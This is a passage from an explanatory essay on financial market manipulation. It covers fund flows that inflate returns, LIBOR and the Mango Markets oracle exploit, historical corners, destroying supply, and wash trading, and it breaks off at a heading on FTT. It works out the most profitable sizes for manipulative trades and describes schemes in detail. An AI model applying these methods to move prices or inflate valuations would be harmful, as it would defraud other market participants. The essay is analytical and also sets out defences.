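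An intermediate version, *Self-Inflated Fund Returns* (March 2025), describes an unnamed thematic ETF whose price quadrupled between March 2020 and August 2021 and then collapsed. Its positions were 20 times the daily trading volume in its stocks, so an inflow of 1 per cent of its assets required it to buy a fifth of a day's volume. Its inflows totalled more than 200 per cent of its assets.

Investors do not appear to distinguish the self-inflated part of a fund's past returns from the rest. Van der Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that new money followed both about as strongly. They attributed around 2 per cent of daily flows to investors chasing past price impact, and 8 to 12 per cent in the least liquid tenth of funds. But the loop is probably weak in most funds. By the revised estimates, a return of 1 per cent eventually draws in about 0.9 per cent of new money. In a fund with an I of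 1, that money raises the price of the holdings by less than another 0.08 per cent, and the effect dies out. For the most illiquid ETF on the 2025 list, with an I of 8.3, the second round would be more than 0.6 per cent, and later rounds would add to it.

The best-known figure from the 2024 paper is that this chasing reallocates about $500 million of wealth a day. Van der Beck and colleagues calculated it by multiplying each fund's assets by the price change attributed to the chasing and adding up the results. The total measures changes in the recorded value of holdings, much of which may be paper gains and losses, so the amount that changed hands could be much smaller. The March 2025 version still included the figure, but the main text of the December revision does not.

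The estimates of how long the price impact lasts have also changed. The 2024 version estimated that about half of it reversed within 5 to 10 days. In the revision, van der Beck and colleagues find no significant reversal in the first 20 days, and base their argument that prices were too high on returns over several years. Among mutual funds that had beaten the market by at least 50 per cent, those with fund illiquidity one standard deviation higher returned about 5 percentage points a year less over the next three years. That estimate uses only 193 observations.

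Managers could prevent most of this by moving into more heavily traded stocks as their funds grow, but they hardly do. When a fund's assets grow by 1 per cent, the illiquidity of its portfolio falls by less than 0.1 per cent. Van der Beck and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that running a large, inflated fund earns high fees and is easier than producing good returns year after year.

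## Moving a reference price that decides a payout

Selling undoes the price rise that buying caused, which is the unravelling problem. A trader can avoid it by holding a contract that pays out according to the price. If the price is high when the contract settles, the other side pays in cash, and the trader keeps the money even if the price falls back an hour later.

A *reference price* is a published or computed price that decides a payout, a loan limit or a valuation elsewhere. The market behind it can be much smaller than the claims that depend on it. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) describes trillions of dollars in loans and swaps that depended on a few surveyed interest rates such as LIBOR. Zhang (2019), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, puts the notional value of interest rate derivatives alone at over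 $100 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it is far larger than the payments themselves.

### The square of the exposure

Suppose an agent's claims pay it X dollars for every dollar of the reference price. Just before settlement, it buys q units in the market that sets this price. As in the last section, each unit bought raises the price by λ, but here the impact is temporary. After settlement, the price returns to its original level and the agent sells its q units at that price, losing an average of λq/2 on each.

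Gain on the claims = Xλq

Loss on the units bought = λq²/2

Profit = Xλq − λq²/2

One more unit adds λX to the gain and λq to the loss, so the agent does best by buying until q equals X. Its profit is then

Best profit = λX²/2

In the last section, an agent bought 100,000 shares, saw the price rise from $10 to $11 and fall back overnight, and lost $50,000. If the same agent also holds claims that pay $100,000 for each dollar the closing price rises, it collects $100,000 and ends $50,000 ahead. With claims ten times as large, it would buy a million shares and drive the price to $20. It would collect $10 million on the claims and lose $5 million on the shares, for a profit of $5 million, a hundred times what it made with the smaller claims.

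The best purchase size does not depend on λ, because a thinner market raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. But the profit rises with λ, so the best target is a thin market with large claims attached to it. Penalties deter small holders much more than large ones. If the expected cost of getting caught is $1 million, manipulation in this example pays only for an agent whose X is above about 447,000.

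These results depend on price impact being linear and on the agent later selling its units without moving the price. If the sale costs as much as the purchase did, the best purchase falls to X/2 and the profit falls to λX²/4, which still grows with the square of the exposure.

The formula takes the agent's claims as given, but a seller who expected manipulation would have charged more for them. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, studied this problem for futures, which are contracts that fix the price of a later trade. Under cash settlement, nobody delivers the asset, and the loser pays the difference between the agreed price and a reference price taken from the spot market, where the asset itself is traded. In their model, some traders know more than others, but an investor with no special knowledge can still expect to profit by taking a futures position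 and then trading in the spot market to move the reference price. Kumar and Seppi find that manipulators' profits fall to zero as more of them join in, but their trading still affects the market's liquidity.

Even a firm that uses futures to protect itself against a price change can have an incentive to manipulate the settlement price, because its payout depends on that price. Onur and Reiffen (2019) show in a model of hedgers that this incentive depends on the trader's position in the contract. In Zhang's model, hedgers manipulate the price by trading the spot good, and all of them can end up worse off.

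Requiring sellers to deliver the actual goods would not eliminate manipulation. Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, proves that for any cash-settled contract there is a delivery-settled one that is harder for a large buyer to corner. But that contract would be easier for large sellers to manipulate.

### LIBOR

Moving a price by trading costs money, but a price based on a survey can be moved for free by changing the answers. Libor, the most important interest rate in the world, was set by a survey of banks for decades.

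LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was meant to be the rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted an estimate of its own borrowing cost. For most of the 2000s, the dollar panel had sixteen banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the remaining eight.

The banks on the panel also held swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for payments that follow LIBOR. According to Onur and Reiffen, banks apparently misreported their borrowing rates to influence the value of these positions. Derivatives traders asked the colleagues who submitted the rates for a higher or lower number, depending on which would benefit their positions that day.

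Dropping the extremes reduced one bank's influence on the average but did not eliminate it. Suppose the middle eight submissions run from 3.00 to 3.07 per cent, and the lowest of the discarded high ones is 3.08. If the bank at 3.00 submits 3.50 instead, its submission is discarded, but 3.08 replaces 3.00 in the middle eight, and the average rises by 0.08/8, or 0.01 of a percentage point. On swaps with a notional value of $100 billion and quarterly payments, that rise is worth $2.5 million. The bank has bought nothing, so there is no λq²/2 to subtract. Several banks acting together could move the average further.

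Barclays settled first, in June 2012, for about $450 million, and other banks later paid far more. But in 2022 a US appeals court overturned the criminal convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the submissions were false. The survey asked at what rate a bank *could* borrow, so several answers might have been true on the same day.

The dollar LIBOR panel closed in June 2023. The main replacement rate is computed from actual overnight loans, so anyone who wants to move it now has to trade.

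### Mango Markets

Mango Markets, the crypto exchange that lent against the market value of holdings, ran as software on a blockchain. It valued those holdings with a price *oracle*, a program that brings outside prices into a blockchain system. Mango's oracle averaged the prices on three other exchanges, according to *CFTC Alleges Manipulative Trading on a Decentralized Digital Asset Platform* (Futures and Derivatives Law Report, 2023).

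The scheme took less than an hour on 11 October 2022. The details come mostly from complaints by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC. Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, had opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and put $5 million into each. According to the SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg*, one account sold the other a large amount of perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. A perpetual future is a contract with no end date whose value follows the token's price. Together, the accounts had no exposure to that price, since one would lose whatever the other gained. But the losing account could lose little more than the money in it, while Mango would lend against the winning account's gain.

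Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that fed the oracle. MNGO's price rose more than thirteenfold in half an hour, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC sues game theorist Avraham Eisenberg for $110m worth "oracle manipulation"*. The law firm Willkie, summarising the CFTC's complaint, puts the artificial value of the winning position at more than $200 million. He borrowed other tokens against this position and withdrew them. The CFTC (2023) values the withdrawals at over $110 million and the SEC at about $116 million. Once the price of MNGO fell, the collateral was worth a small fraction of the loan.

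Like the borrower described earlier, Eisenberg walked away from a loan against a false mark, but he had made the mark himself, and the loss fell on Mango's other users. A few days later, he said publicly that he had used the exchange as designed and that his strategy was legal and "highly profitable". The Block's *Avraham 'Avi' Eisenberg pushes to have earlier Mango Markets conviction cleared* reports that he returned $67 million and that Mango's users voted to let him keep $47 million.

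On 18 April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, as Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Trader Convicted in $110 Million Mango Markets Fraud* (2024) reported. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still pursue the commodities charges.

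The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. According to Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025), the judge noted that the platform had no rule against manipulation, did not formally require users to repay loans and did not require them to maintain enough collateral. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's "actual value" automatically. That is true only if actual value means the current mark. The oracle had correctly averaged three real prices, but nobody could have sold the position for anything like $200 million.

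The court overturned the two commodities convictions on venue grounds. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors had not shown that the trial belonged in New York.

The government appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors argue that "borrow" plainly conveys an intention to repay. They also cite instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid. The guide looks like their strongest evidence, because the acquittal rested on the absence of any such rule.

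The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet, but two other decisions in 2026 favor Eisenberg's side. In *Abouammo v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that venue depends on where the charged conduct took place, not on where people felt its effects. Anello and Albert (2026), in *Has SCOTUS Scrapped Local Feds' Expansive View of Venue?*, expect the existing rules for wire fraud to survive, so the ruling may matter more for the commodities charges. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, relied on the Mango decision when she acquitted two brothers accused of taking about $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. She contrasted Ethereum with regulated exchanges, whose rules forbid traders to place orders they intend to cancel, so an exchange that wants the protection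 of fraud law may need to write down its rules.

### Making a reference price harder to move

Rules help only after the price has been moved, and only if someone can find and sue the manipulator. The people who design a reference price can also make moving it less profitable.

One way is to average the price over time. Suppose the reference price is the average over N intervals, and the impact of each purchase fades before the next interval begins. A purchase now moves the reference price by only 1/N as much. The agent does best by buying X/N units in every interval, and its total profit falls to

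Best profit with averaging = λX²/(2N)

With 20 intervals, the $5 million from the earlier example becomes $250,000. This reduction depends on the assumption that the price impact fades. If one purchase at the start keeps the price up for the whole window, averaging doesn't reduce the manipulator's gain, so the window has to be much longer than the impact lasts.

A long averaging window makes the reference price out of date. If a token falls steadily from 100 to 40 over an hour, its average for that hour is 70. A lender who advances 60 per cent of the average will lend 42 against a token worth 40, so the borrower can gain by defaulting, even without manipulating the price.

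The designer also has to decide how much each trade should count. If every trade counts equally, an agent can move the average cheaply with tiny trades. Suppose the window has 100 trades of 1,000 shares each, and the agent's X is 1,000,000. Buying one share at $1 above the fair price raises the average by about a cent, which is worth about $10,000 to the agent. In a volume-weighted average price (VWAP), each trade counts in proportion to its size. The same one-share trade is then worth only about $10, and the agent would have to overpay by $1 on 1,000 shares to gain nearly $10,000.

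Small trades should therefore count for little. Above some size, it may be safe to let the weight level off, because someone who overpays on a large trade already loses a lot. This would stop a few huge trades from dominating the average, but traders could then split one large trade into several medium ones and gain weight at no extra cost. In the 2014 version of their paper, Duffie and Dworczak prove that if the administrator can neither detect nor deter such splitting, VWAP, which weights each trade in proportion to its size, is the best unbiased reference price among all weighted averages of the trades. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies the only weighted average that withstands a certain form of collusion between traders.

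VWAP gives up some accuracy for this. Suppose every trade price misses the fair value by a random error of the same typical size, and one of the 100 trades makes up half the volume. An equal-weighted average of all 100 prices would have a typical error one tenth that of a single trade. VWAP's typical error would be about half that of a single trade, because the largest trade gets half the weight. The loss is smaller if traders price large trades more carefully, as they probably do.

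VWAP also leaves some manipulation profitable. For every dollar the agent overpays for shares, it gains X/V dollars, so it makes money whenever its claims X are larger than the total volume V in the window. The agent above had claims ten times that volume.

Trimming, which LIBOR used, discards the highest and lowest inputs. A median of three exchanges would have excluded a false price on any one of them, but Eisenberg bought on all three. Trimming also slows the response to real news, because a price that moves first on one exchange looks the same as an error until the others follow.

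A cap on how fast the reference price can move would have stopped the Mango scheme as Eisenberg carried it out. With a limit of 10 per cent an hour, a thirteenfold rise would have taken about 27 hours, and he would have had to keep buying from everyone who wanted to sell MNGO at many times its usual price. After a real crash, though, the cap keeps the reference price too high. If the true price halves at once, the capped price needs about seven hours to catch up, and until then lenders advance money against value that no longer exists.

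Limiting the exposure avoids these errors because it leaves the reference price alone. An exchange can cap the position each trader holds, or the total it will lend against a token. Since the profit depends on X², halving the largest permitted position removes three quarters of the profit. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, which is difficult on an exchange that lets anyone open two accounts anonymously. It also stops honest firms from hedging as much as they would like.

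## Cornering a market and destroying supply

Eisenberg raised the price of MNGO by buying it. A trader who already controls most of an asset's supply can instead raise the price by refusing to sell, provided that other people have to obtain the asset. This trader has a *corner*, which means control of enough of the available supply to dictate the price to those who need it. A *squeeze* is a milder form in which supply is short and the price jumps, but no single holder controls nearly all of the supply.

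The people who need the asset are usually those who have sold it without owning it. In a futures market, they have promised to deliver goods on a set date. In a share market, they are short sellers, who have borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less before they have to return them.

### Burying the corpse

Suppose Chicago's warehouses hold 10 million bushels of wheat, worth $5 each. A trader quietly buys futures at $5 for 15 million bushels, deliverable in Chicago in May. The sellers aren't worried, because most buyers of futures sell their contracts back before they expire, but in May this buyer asks for the wheat.

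The sellers must now deliver wheat or buy their contracts back from the trader. When the local stock runs out, they must pay to ship wheat from further away and outbid buyers there, so each extra bushel costs more than the last. If the trader insists on delivery of 12 million bushels, the last one might cost $7. Any seller would then pay up to $7 a bushel to get out of a contract, so the trader sells back the other 3 million bushels at that price, for a gain of $6 million.

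But the trader now owns 12 million bushels in a city that has far more wheat than it wants. When the squeeze ends, the local price falls below $5. Traders call the disposal of this stock *burying the corpse*. If N is the number of bushels under contract and D the number delivered, then

Profit = (N − D) × (squeeze price − price paid) − D × (price paid − price afterwards)

If the 12 million bushels sell for an average of $4.60, the trader loses $4.8 million on them but ends up $1.2 million ahead overall. At $4.40, the trader loses $7.2 million on them and $1.2 million overall. At the height of the squeeze, with the wheat marked at $7, the accounts would have shown a gain of $30 million.

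Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, counts 124 corners and squeezes in American commodity markets between 1867 and 1921. Some ended badly because the manipulator underestimated how much of the commodity a high price would bring to market, as in the Leiter wheat corner of 1898. In Chicago's market for ribs, some traders cut up the ribs they had received before selling them, so that nobody could deliver them against a later contract.

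A corner depends on secrecy, because sellers who saw a squeeze coming would charge the expected squeeze price on all 15 million bushels. The trader would recover that price on only 3 million, and would lose money. Pirrong adapted Kyle's model to show how a manipulator can hide among the random orders of other traders, which is easier when there are many such orders. A corner therefore works best where the contract trades heavily and the goods deliverable under it are scarce, whereas the methods in the last two sections worked best in thin markets. In 1989 the Ferruzzi company built up a position in Chicago soybeans five times the deliverable supply, while accounting for less than 1 per cent of trading in the July contract. Barges were soon carrying soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago while others carried them back down.

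### Fourteen corners

In *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (2004), Allen, Litov and Mei studied 14 American corners between 1863 and 1980, of which twelve were in company shares, one in gold and one in silver. They collected the prices by hand from old newspapers. They class ten as successful, meaning the manipulator held almost all the tradable shares and could dictate the price.

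On average, prices rose by 3.3 per cent a day over the eleven trading days that ended with the corner, compared with 0.4 per cent a day before that. They fell by 2.9 per cent a day over the next ten. In the successful corners, the fall cancelled the whole abnormal gain. On the day of a successful corner, the price jumped by an average of 7.6 standard deviations, or about 2.6 if one railway, Northern Pacific, is excluded.

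In 1901, J. P. Morgan and a group led by Edward Harriman cornered the shares of the Northern Pacific railway without planning to. They were competing for control of the company and together bought nearly all its shares. On 9 May, short sellers discovered that they couldn't find any shares to return, and the price rose from $170 to $1,000 in a day. Morgan and Harriman let them settle at $150 a share the next day. Over the following ten days, trading averaged fewer than 1,000 shares a day, down from about 119,000. Anyone who had valued a large holding at $1,000 a share could not have sold it for anything near that.

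Two of the four failures happened because more shares turned up. In March 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt seemed to have bought more shares in the Erie Railroad than existed. But Daniel Drew, a director who had sold the shares short, converted a hidden issue of bonds into new shares and flooded the market with them. Vanderbilt had already spent $7 million. When Drew tried to corner Erie himself in 1872, his opponent Jay Gould turned out to have enough shares to deliver.

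The authorities stopped the other two. Gould's gold corner collapsed on 24 September 1869, when the US government sold some of its reserve. He had expected the sale and had secretly sold his own gold while urging his friends to keep buying. The fourth corner, in silver, failed after an exchange limited how many contracts a trader could hold.

The ten successes in fourteen cases can't be treated as a success rate, because the cases come from a published chronology of Wall Street, which would have missed attempts that failed quietly. "Successful" also refers to control, not profit. The president of the Piggly Wiggly grocery chain cornered its shares in March 1923, but the New York Stock Exchange delisted them and let the short sellers settle cheaply.

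### Silver, 1979–80

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil magnate, began buying silver in 1974 as protection against inflation. In the summer of 1979 they, their relatives and companies linked to them started buying much more. According to the SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), the group held more than 195 million ounces by the end of the year, about half of it through futures. One estimate put world silver stocks at 1.3 billion ounces.

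Silver cost less than $10 an ounce before August 1979. It reached $34.45 on 31 December and passed $50 on 17 January 1980. The SEC staff put the "apparent value" of the group's position at about $6.6 billion at the end of December, assuming the group could have sold all of it near the quoted price. At $50 an ounce, the apparent value of the same quantity would have been about $9.8 billion.

During the boom, the exchanges raised the deposits they required, capped positions and allowed only trades that reduced existing ones. The price began to fall in late January and was down to $10.80 by 27 March. The Hunts had borrowed against their bullion, and they had to put up more cash for their futures every time the price fell. In late March they stopped paying. They owed about $1.75 billion, not counting the cash due on their futures.

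For a while, the accounts did not show the full losses. Exchange rules stopped most silver futures from falling by more than a set amount each day, so their listed prices lagged behind the market. By 27 March, they were on average $13.26 an ounce above the price at which anyone would trade. Brokers still valued accounts at the listed prices. On 28 March, one Hunt company's account at Merrill Lynch was $64 million in credit at those prices but more than $80 million in deficit at market prices.

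At the end of April, with silver at $14.05, Bunker Hunt's silver was worth $562 million and he owed $679 million. Herbert Hunt had $569 million of silver and owed $592 million. These figures exclude relatives and companies, which the $6.6 billion included. The brothers still had other assets, including oil, but did not keep them for long. In 1988 a federal court decided that they and their brother Lamar had illegally tried to corner the market, and ordered them to pay $130 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Hunt Becomes Billionaire on Oil After Silver Bankruptcy*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that taxes and court judgments would take most of what Bunker had left.

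Pirrong doubts that the Hunts' silver buying was a classic corner, or at least that it was only a corner. The Hunts certainly bought an enormous amount with borrowed money, which would have raised the price even if they had never planned to squeeze anyone.

### Volkswagen, October 2008

Porsche made far more from Volkswagen's shares. It had been building up a stake in the much larger company since 2005, partly through cash-settled options, which pay the difference between the share price and a fixed price. German rules did not clearly require Porsche to disclose these options. Allen, Haas and colleagues explain in *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (2020) that the bank that sold Porsche the options protected itself through contracts with other banks, which held Volkswagen shares as a hedge. Each of these banks kept its holding below the level at which it would have had to report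 it, so hardly anyone knew that the shares were off the market.

On Sunday 26 October 2008, Porsche announced that it held 42.6 per cent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and options on another 31.5 per cent. The state of Lower Saxony owned 20.1 per cent, which left 5.8 per cent. Short sellers had borrowed and sold almost 13 per cent, according to MoneyWeek's *Hedge funds 'in tears' as VW shares soar*. The share price rose from €210.52 on the Friday before the announcement to €1,005.01 on the Tuesday after it, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. For a short time, Volkswagen was the most valuable listed company in the world.

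Volkswagen had about 295 million ordinary shares, so Porsche's 42.6 per cent stake was valued at roughly €126 billion at the peak, up from €26 billion on the Friday. Allen and colleagues estimate that Porsche made at least €6 billion from the squeeze. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* reports a similar gain on the options later. Porsche therefore kept roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the rise in its measured wealth. It could not have turned the rest into cash. On the Wednesday, Porsche said it would settle options on up to 5 per cent of the shares, and the price fell the same day.

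Whether Porsche meant to cause the squeeze is disputed. Porsche said its announcement would let short sellers close their positions "without rush and without facing major risks". Three days later, it blamed them for the price in *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (Porsche SE, 2008). Allen and colleagues argue that the squeeze was a manipulation to save Porsche from insolvency. Porsche had in effect insured other investors against a fall in more than half of Volkswagen's shares, and as the price dropped that October it faced demands for cash almost daily. That is a strong motive, but German prosecutors never obtained a conviction for market abuse.

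Porsche also had few shares to sell at falling prices after the corner, because it wanted to keep them. Its profit was real and came from short sellers, who lost more than €20 billion.

### Making a good scarce for ever

The high price in a corner lasts only as long as the squeeze. If the owner destroys part of the supply, the price can stay high.

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Origin of Public Wealth* (1804), James Maitland, Earl of Lauderdale, argued that private riches can grow while public wealth shrinks. He defined public wealth as everything that people desire because it is useful or delightful to them, and private riches as the part of it that is also scarce, since nobody pays for what is freely available. If someone made water scarce in a country with plenty of it, the owners of the remaining water would become rich and everyone else would be worse off. Adding up private fortunes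 would therefore be a poor way to measure a nation's wealth. Adam Smith had already reported that the Dutch were said to create such scarcity by burning spices in fertile years, when the crop was larger than they could sell at a good profit.

Suppose a good has the demand curve P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units on sale, and one owner has all 80 units. The price is 20, so the holding is worth 1,600. If the owner burns 30 units, the price rises to 50 and the remaining 50 units are worth 2,500. *Buyers' surplus* in the table is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

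| | 80 units | 50 units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Owner receives | 1,600 | 2,500 | +900 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 1,250 | −1,950 |
| Owner and buyers together | 4,800 | 3,750 | −1,050 |

The owner can sell all 50 units at 50 each, so the 2,500 is cash and not just a paper valuation. The 1,050 is what the burnt units would have been worth to the people who would have used them.

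David Ricardo answered Lauderdale in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He agreed that the owner of the water would be richer, but said that everyone else would be poorer by exactly the same amount, because they would have to give up corn and shoes for something they used to get free. He is right if the water acquires an owner and people use as much as before. If the owner destroys some of it, the others lose more than the owner gains, as in the table. By the earlier test, the owner's gain is taken from other people.

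Burning stock pays only under certain conditions. Here, an owner of all the supply gains from destruction only if it has more than 50 units, because beyond that point an extra unit lowers the price of the others by more than it brings in. Competitors also matter. If the agent owns q of the 80 units and other people own the rest, burning d of its own leaves it with (q − d) × (20 + d), and the most it can gain is

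Best gain from burning = (q − 20)²/4, for q above 20

An owner of all 80 units is left with holdings worth 900 after the burning, but an owner of 40 is left with only 100, while the other owners gain 400 without burning anything. Over time, buyers may find substitutes or new producers may enter. Reducing supply raises prices most for necessities. In the 1690s, the English statistician Gregory King estimated that a harvest one tenth below normal raised the price of corn by three tenths, which would make the smaller crop worth 17 per cent more.

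When an objective is defined on one agent's wealth, destroying supply is harder to deal with than a false mark. An auditor would find real buyers paying 50 in an open market, and the money would buy more of everything else. Better valuation can even give the agent a reason to destroy supply. An agent scored on marks has no reason to burn anything, because it can keep 30 units off the market and mark all 80 at 50, for a score of 4,000. If the designer counts only the cash that selling the whole holding would raise, hoarding scores 1,600 and burning the 30 units scores 2,500.

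Forbidding the agent to burn its own stock would not be enough, because it could still produce less, as monopolists do, or damage someone else's stock. An agent with only 10 of the 80 units gains 10 for each unit that another owner loses, without losing any of its own. Scoring the agent on everybody's combined marked wealth would not help either. That total rises by 900 when the 30 units burn, which was Lauderdale's point. To count the burning as a loss, the objective would have to include what the buyers went without, which market prices don't measure.

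## Trades with oneself or with friendly parties

An owner who only wants a higher valuation can buy the asset from itself, whereas one who corners a market or burns stock needs real buyers to pay the higher price. An exchange records a price whenever a buy order meets a sell order, even if one person placed both, and anyone who values holdings at the last price will use it.

### Three ledgers

Suppose one person controls two accounts. Account A holds 1,000 tokens that last traded at $1, and account B holds $1,000 in cash. A sells ten tokens to B at $10 each.

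| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in A and B | 1,000 and 0 | 990 and 10 |
| Cash in A and B | $0 and $1,000 | $100 and $900 |
| Last price | $1 | $10 |
| Marked wealth of both accounts | $2,000 | $11,000 |

This is a *wash trade*. The owner still has 1,000 tokens and $1,000, less any fees, but marked wealth has risen by $9,000. American law forbids wash trades in securities and derivatives.

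On an exchange with a public order book, traders can't normally choose whom they trade with. If a stranger is offering tokens at $1.05, B's order will buy those first, so the two accounts can trade with each other only at prices between the best bid and the best offer. That gap may be a fraction of a cent in a busy market, but in a thin one it can be wide enough for their trades to move the mark a long way.

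The second form needs two firms. Each sells the other the same amount of electricity, at the same moment and the same price.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| Purchases | $100 million | $100 million |
| Profit | $0 | $0 |

This *round trip* leaves marked wealth unchanged, but it raises reported sales, which matters if investors value a firm at a multiple of its sales. The firms can choose almost any price, because the two payments cancel. A swap of assets can raise marked wealth directly. Suppose two firms swap similar buildings, each carried in the accounts at $20 million, at an agreed price of $100 million each. Both firms can show a gain of $80 million if their auditors accept the price.

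In the third form, someone buys a small stake at a high price to revalue a large one. Suppose an investor owns 200 of a start-up's 1,000 shares, which are worth $10 each and carried at that price. The investor then buys ten new shares from the company at $50 each.

| | Before | After, at the $50 mark | After, at true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's shares | $2,000 | $10,500 | $2,183 |
| Cash spent | $0 | −$500 | −$500 |
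| Total | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,683 |

The investor has lost $317 but raised its marked wealth by $8,000. A buyer with no older shares to mark up would have lost nearly $400 on the same ten shares.

### How much trading is fake

The best measurements of wash trading are of volume, because traders often want to inflate it. Crypto exchanges, for example, attract customers by ranking high on websites that sort them by reported volume. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 448 million transactions on 29 exchanges from July to November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence and served as the regulated comparison group.

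They first looked at the leading digit of each trade's size. In many kinds of data that grow by multiplication, the leading digits follow Benford's law:

Share of numbers that begin with N = log₁₀(1 + 1/N)

About 30 per cent of trade sizes should therefore begin with 1 and under 5 per cent with 9. Cong and colleagues also tested whether trades clustered at round sizes, as they do when people choose the amounts, and whether very large trades were about as common as in other financial markets. The regulated exchanges passed every test. The ten better-known unregulated exchanges failed about a fifth of the tests, and the other sixteen failed more than 60 per cent.

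Cong and colleagues used round trade sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. Suppose that 30 per cent of volume on honest exchanges is in round sizes, and another exchange reports a volume of 100, of which only 6 is round. The 6 would normally come with 14 of unrounded volume, so about 80 of the 100 looks fake. Using a regression version of this method, they estimated that 77.5 per cent of volume on the unregulated exchanges was wash trading.

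The estimate assumes that genuine traders are much the same on every exchange. If unregulated exchanges attract more honest trading programs, which have no reason to prefer round sizes, it is too high. Using Benford's law alone, Cong and colleagues got a much lower but still substantial figure of 16.3 per cent, which they regard as a lower bound because fake trades can have plausible first digits.

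Cong and colleagues found that in weeks with more wash trading, prices on unregulated exchanges were higher relative to those on regulated ones, and that these prices tended to fall back the following week. The researchers make no causal claim, and they found that wash trading also increased after prices had risen.

Researchers can learn more when they can see who traded. Polymarket is a prediction market that sells contracts paying $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and its trades are public on a blockchain. A Columbia University group first posted a study of it in November 2025. The study had not been peer reviewed at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025). The January 2026 version, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), analyses every trade from November 2022 to October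 2025.

One method for detecting wash trading gives each account a starting score for how consistently it closes the positions it opens. It then repeatedly averages that score with the scores of the account's trading partners. An honest market maker also closes positions quickly, but it trades with ordinary customers, whose lower scores reduce its own. Wash traders mostly trade with one another, so their scores stay high.

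By this measure, nearly 25 per cent of Polymarket's volume looked like wash trading. The share was 45 per cent in sports markets and 3 per cent in crypto markets. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60 per cent in December 2024, fell below 5 per cent by May 2025 and rose to about 20 per cent in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, and many users hoped it would one day give free tokens to its most active traders.

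Sirolly and colleagues stress that they have no proof of who owns most of the accounts, but some of the examples are hard to explain innocently. In November 2024, accounts named MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The contracts were worth about $7,200, and the trades added roughly $645,000 to the market's volume. Then a stranger's order interrupted the trading and left both accounts holding contracts they probably hadn't meant to keep. Groups of wash traders typically lost money overall because of such interruptions.

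In another example, from a market on an American football award, one account bought 1,000 "No" contracts at 94.9 cents while a linked account took the other side. Less than two minutes later, they closed both positions with each other at 98.4 cents. The first account gained $35 and the linked account lost the same amount. The price of "No" also rose by 3.5 cents without anyone else trading.

### Round trips in electricity

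CMS Energy, which owned a large Michigan utility, wanted its small trading division to look bigger. The division's head believed that some towns and cooperatives would deal only with prominent traders, such as the top 20 in the trade press rankings. According to the SEC's *CMS Energy Corp. and Terry Woolley* (2004), the division worked out how much volume it needed and in July 2000 made a $380 million round trip of 10 million megawatt hours, about a thousand times the size of a typical power trade.

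The division climbed from 56th to 18th in the rankings. Over about a year, CMS recorded $5.2 billion of false sales and an equal amount of false expenses, so its earnings didn't change. The false sales made up 36 per cent of its revenue for the first three quarters of 2001. They helped CMS rise from 287th to 156th on the Fortune 500, which ranks companies by revenue.

CMS's auditor noticed the first trade but did not object, treating it as a one-off. By October 2001 the auditor had told CMS to record such sales only if both sides bore real risk, ownership of the electricity passed to the buyer, and the parties paid each other the full amounts. The round trips met none of these conditions, but CMS kept recording them for another quarter. It later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

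On 15 November 2001, CMS made two more enormous trades, which the other party called "Operation Volume". That party was probably Dynegy, a Texas energy company that made two giant round trips the same day. Dynegy told investors that it had been testing its online platform at a customer's request and that "no one else saw the transactions" (CNN, 2002). But the SEC alleged that Dynegy had included one of the trades in a January press release about growing traffic on the platform, and had counted both trades in the volume and revenue it reported in April. Reliant, previously CMS's main partner, removed $3.8 billion of revenue from its 1999 to 2001 accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Settles SEC Trading Probe*.

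These companies mainly wanted higher trading volume. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Probe Dubious Trading of Electricity* thought that round-trip trades could also nudge up the market price, so traders would earn more on their real sales.

### FTT

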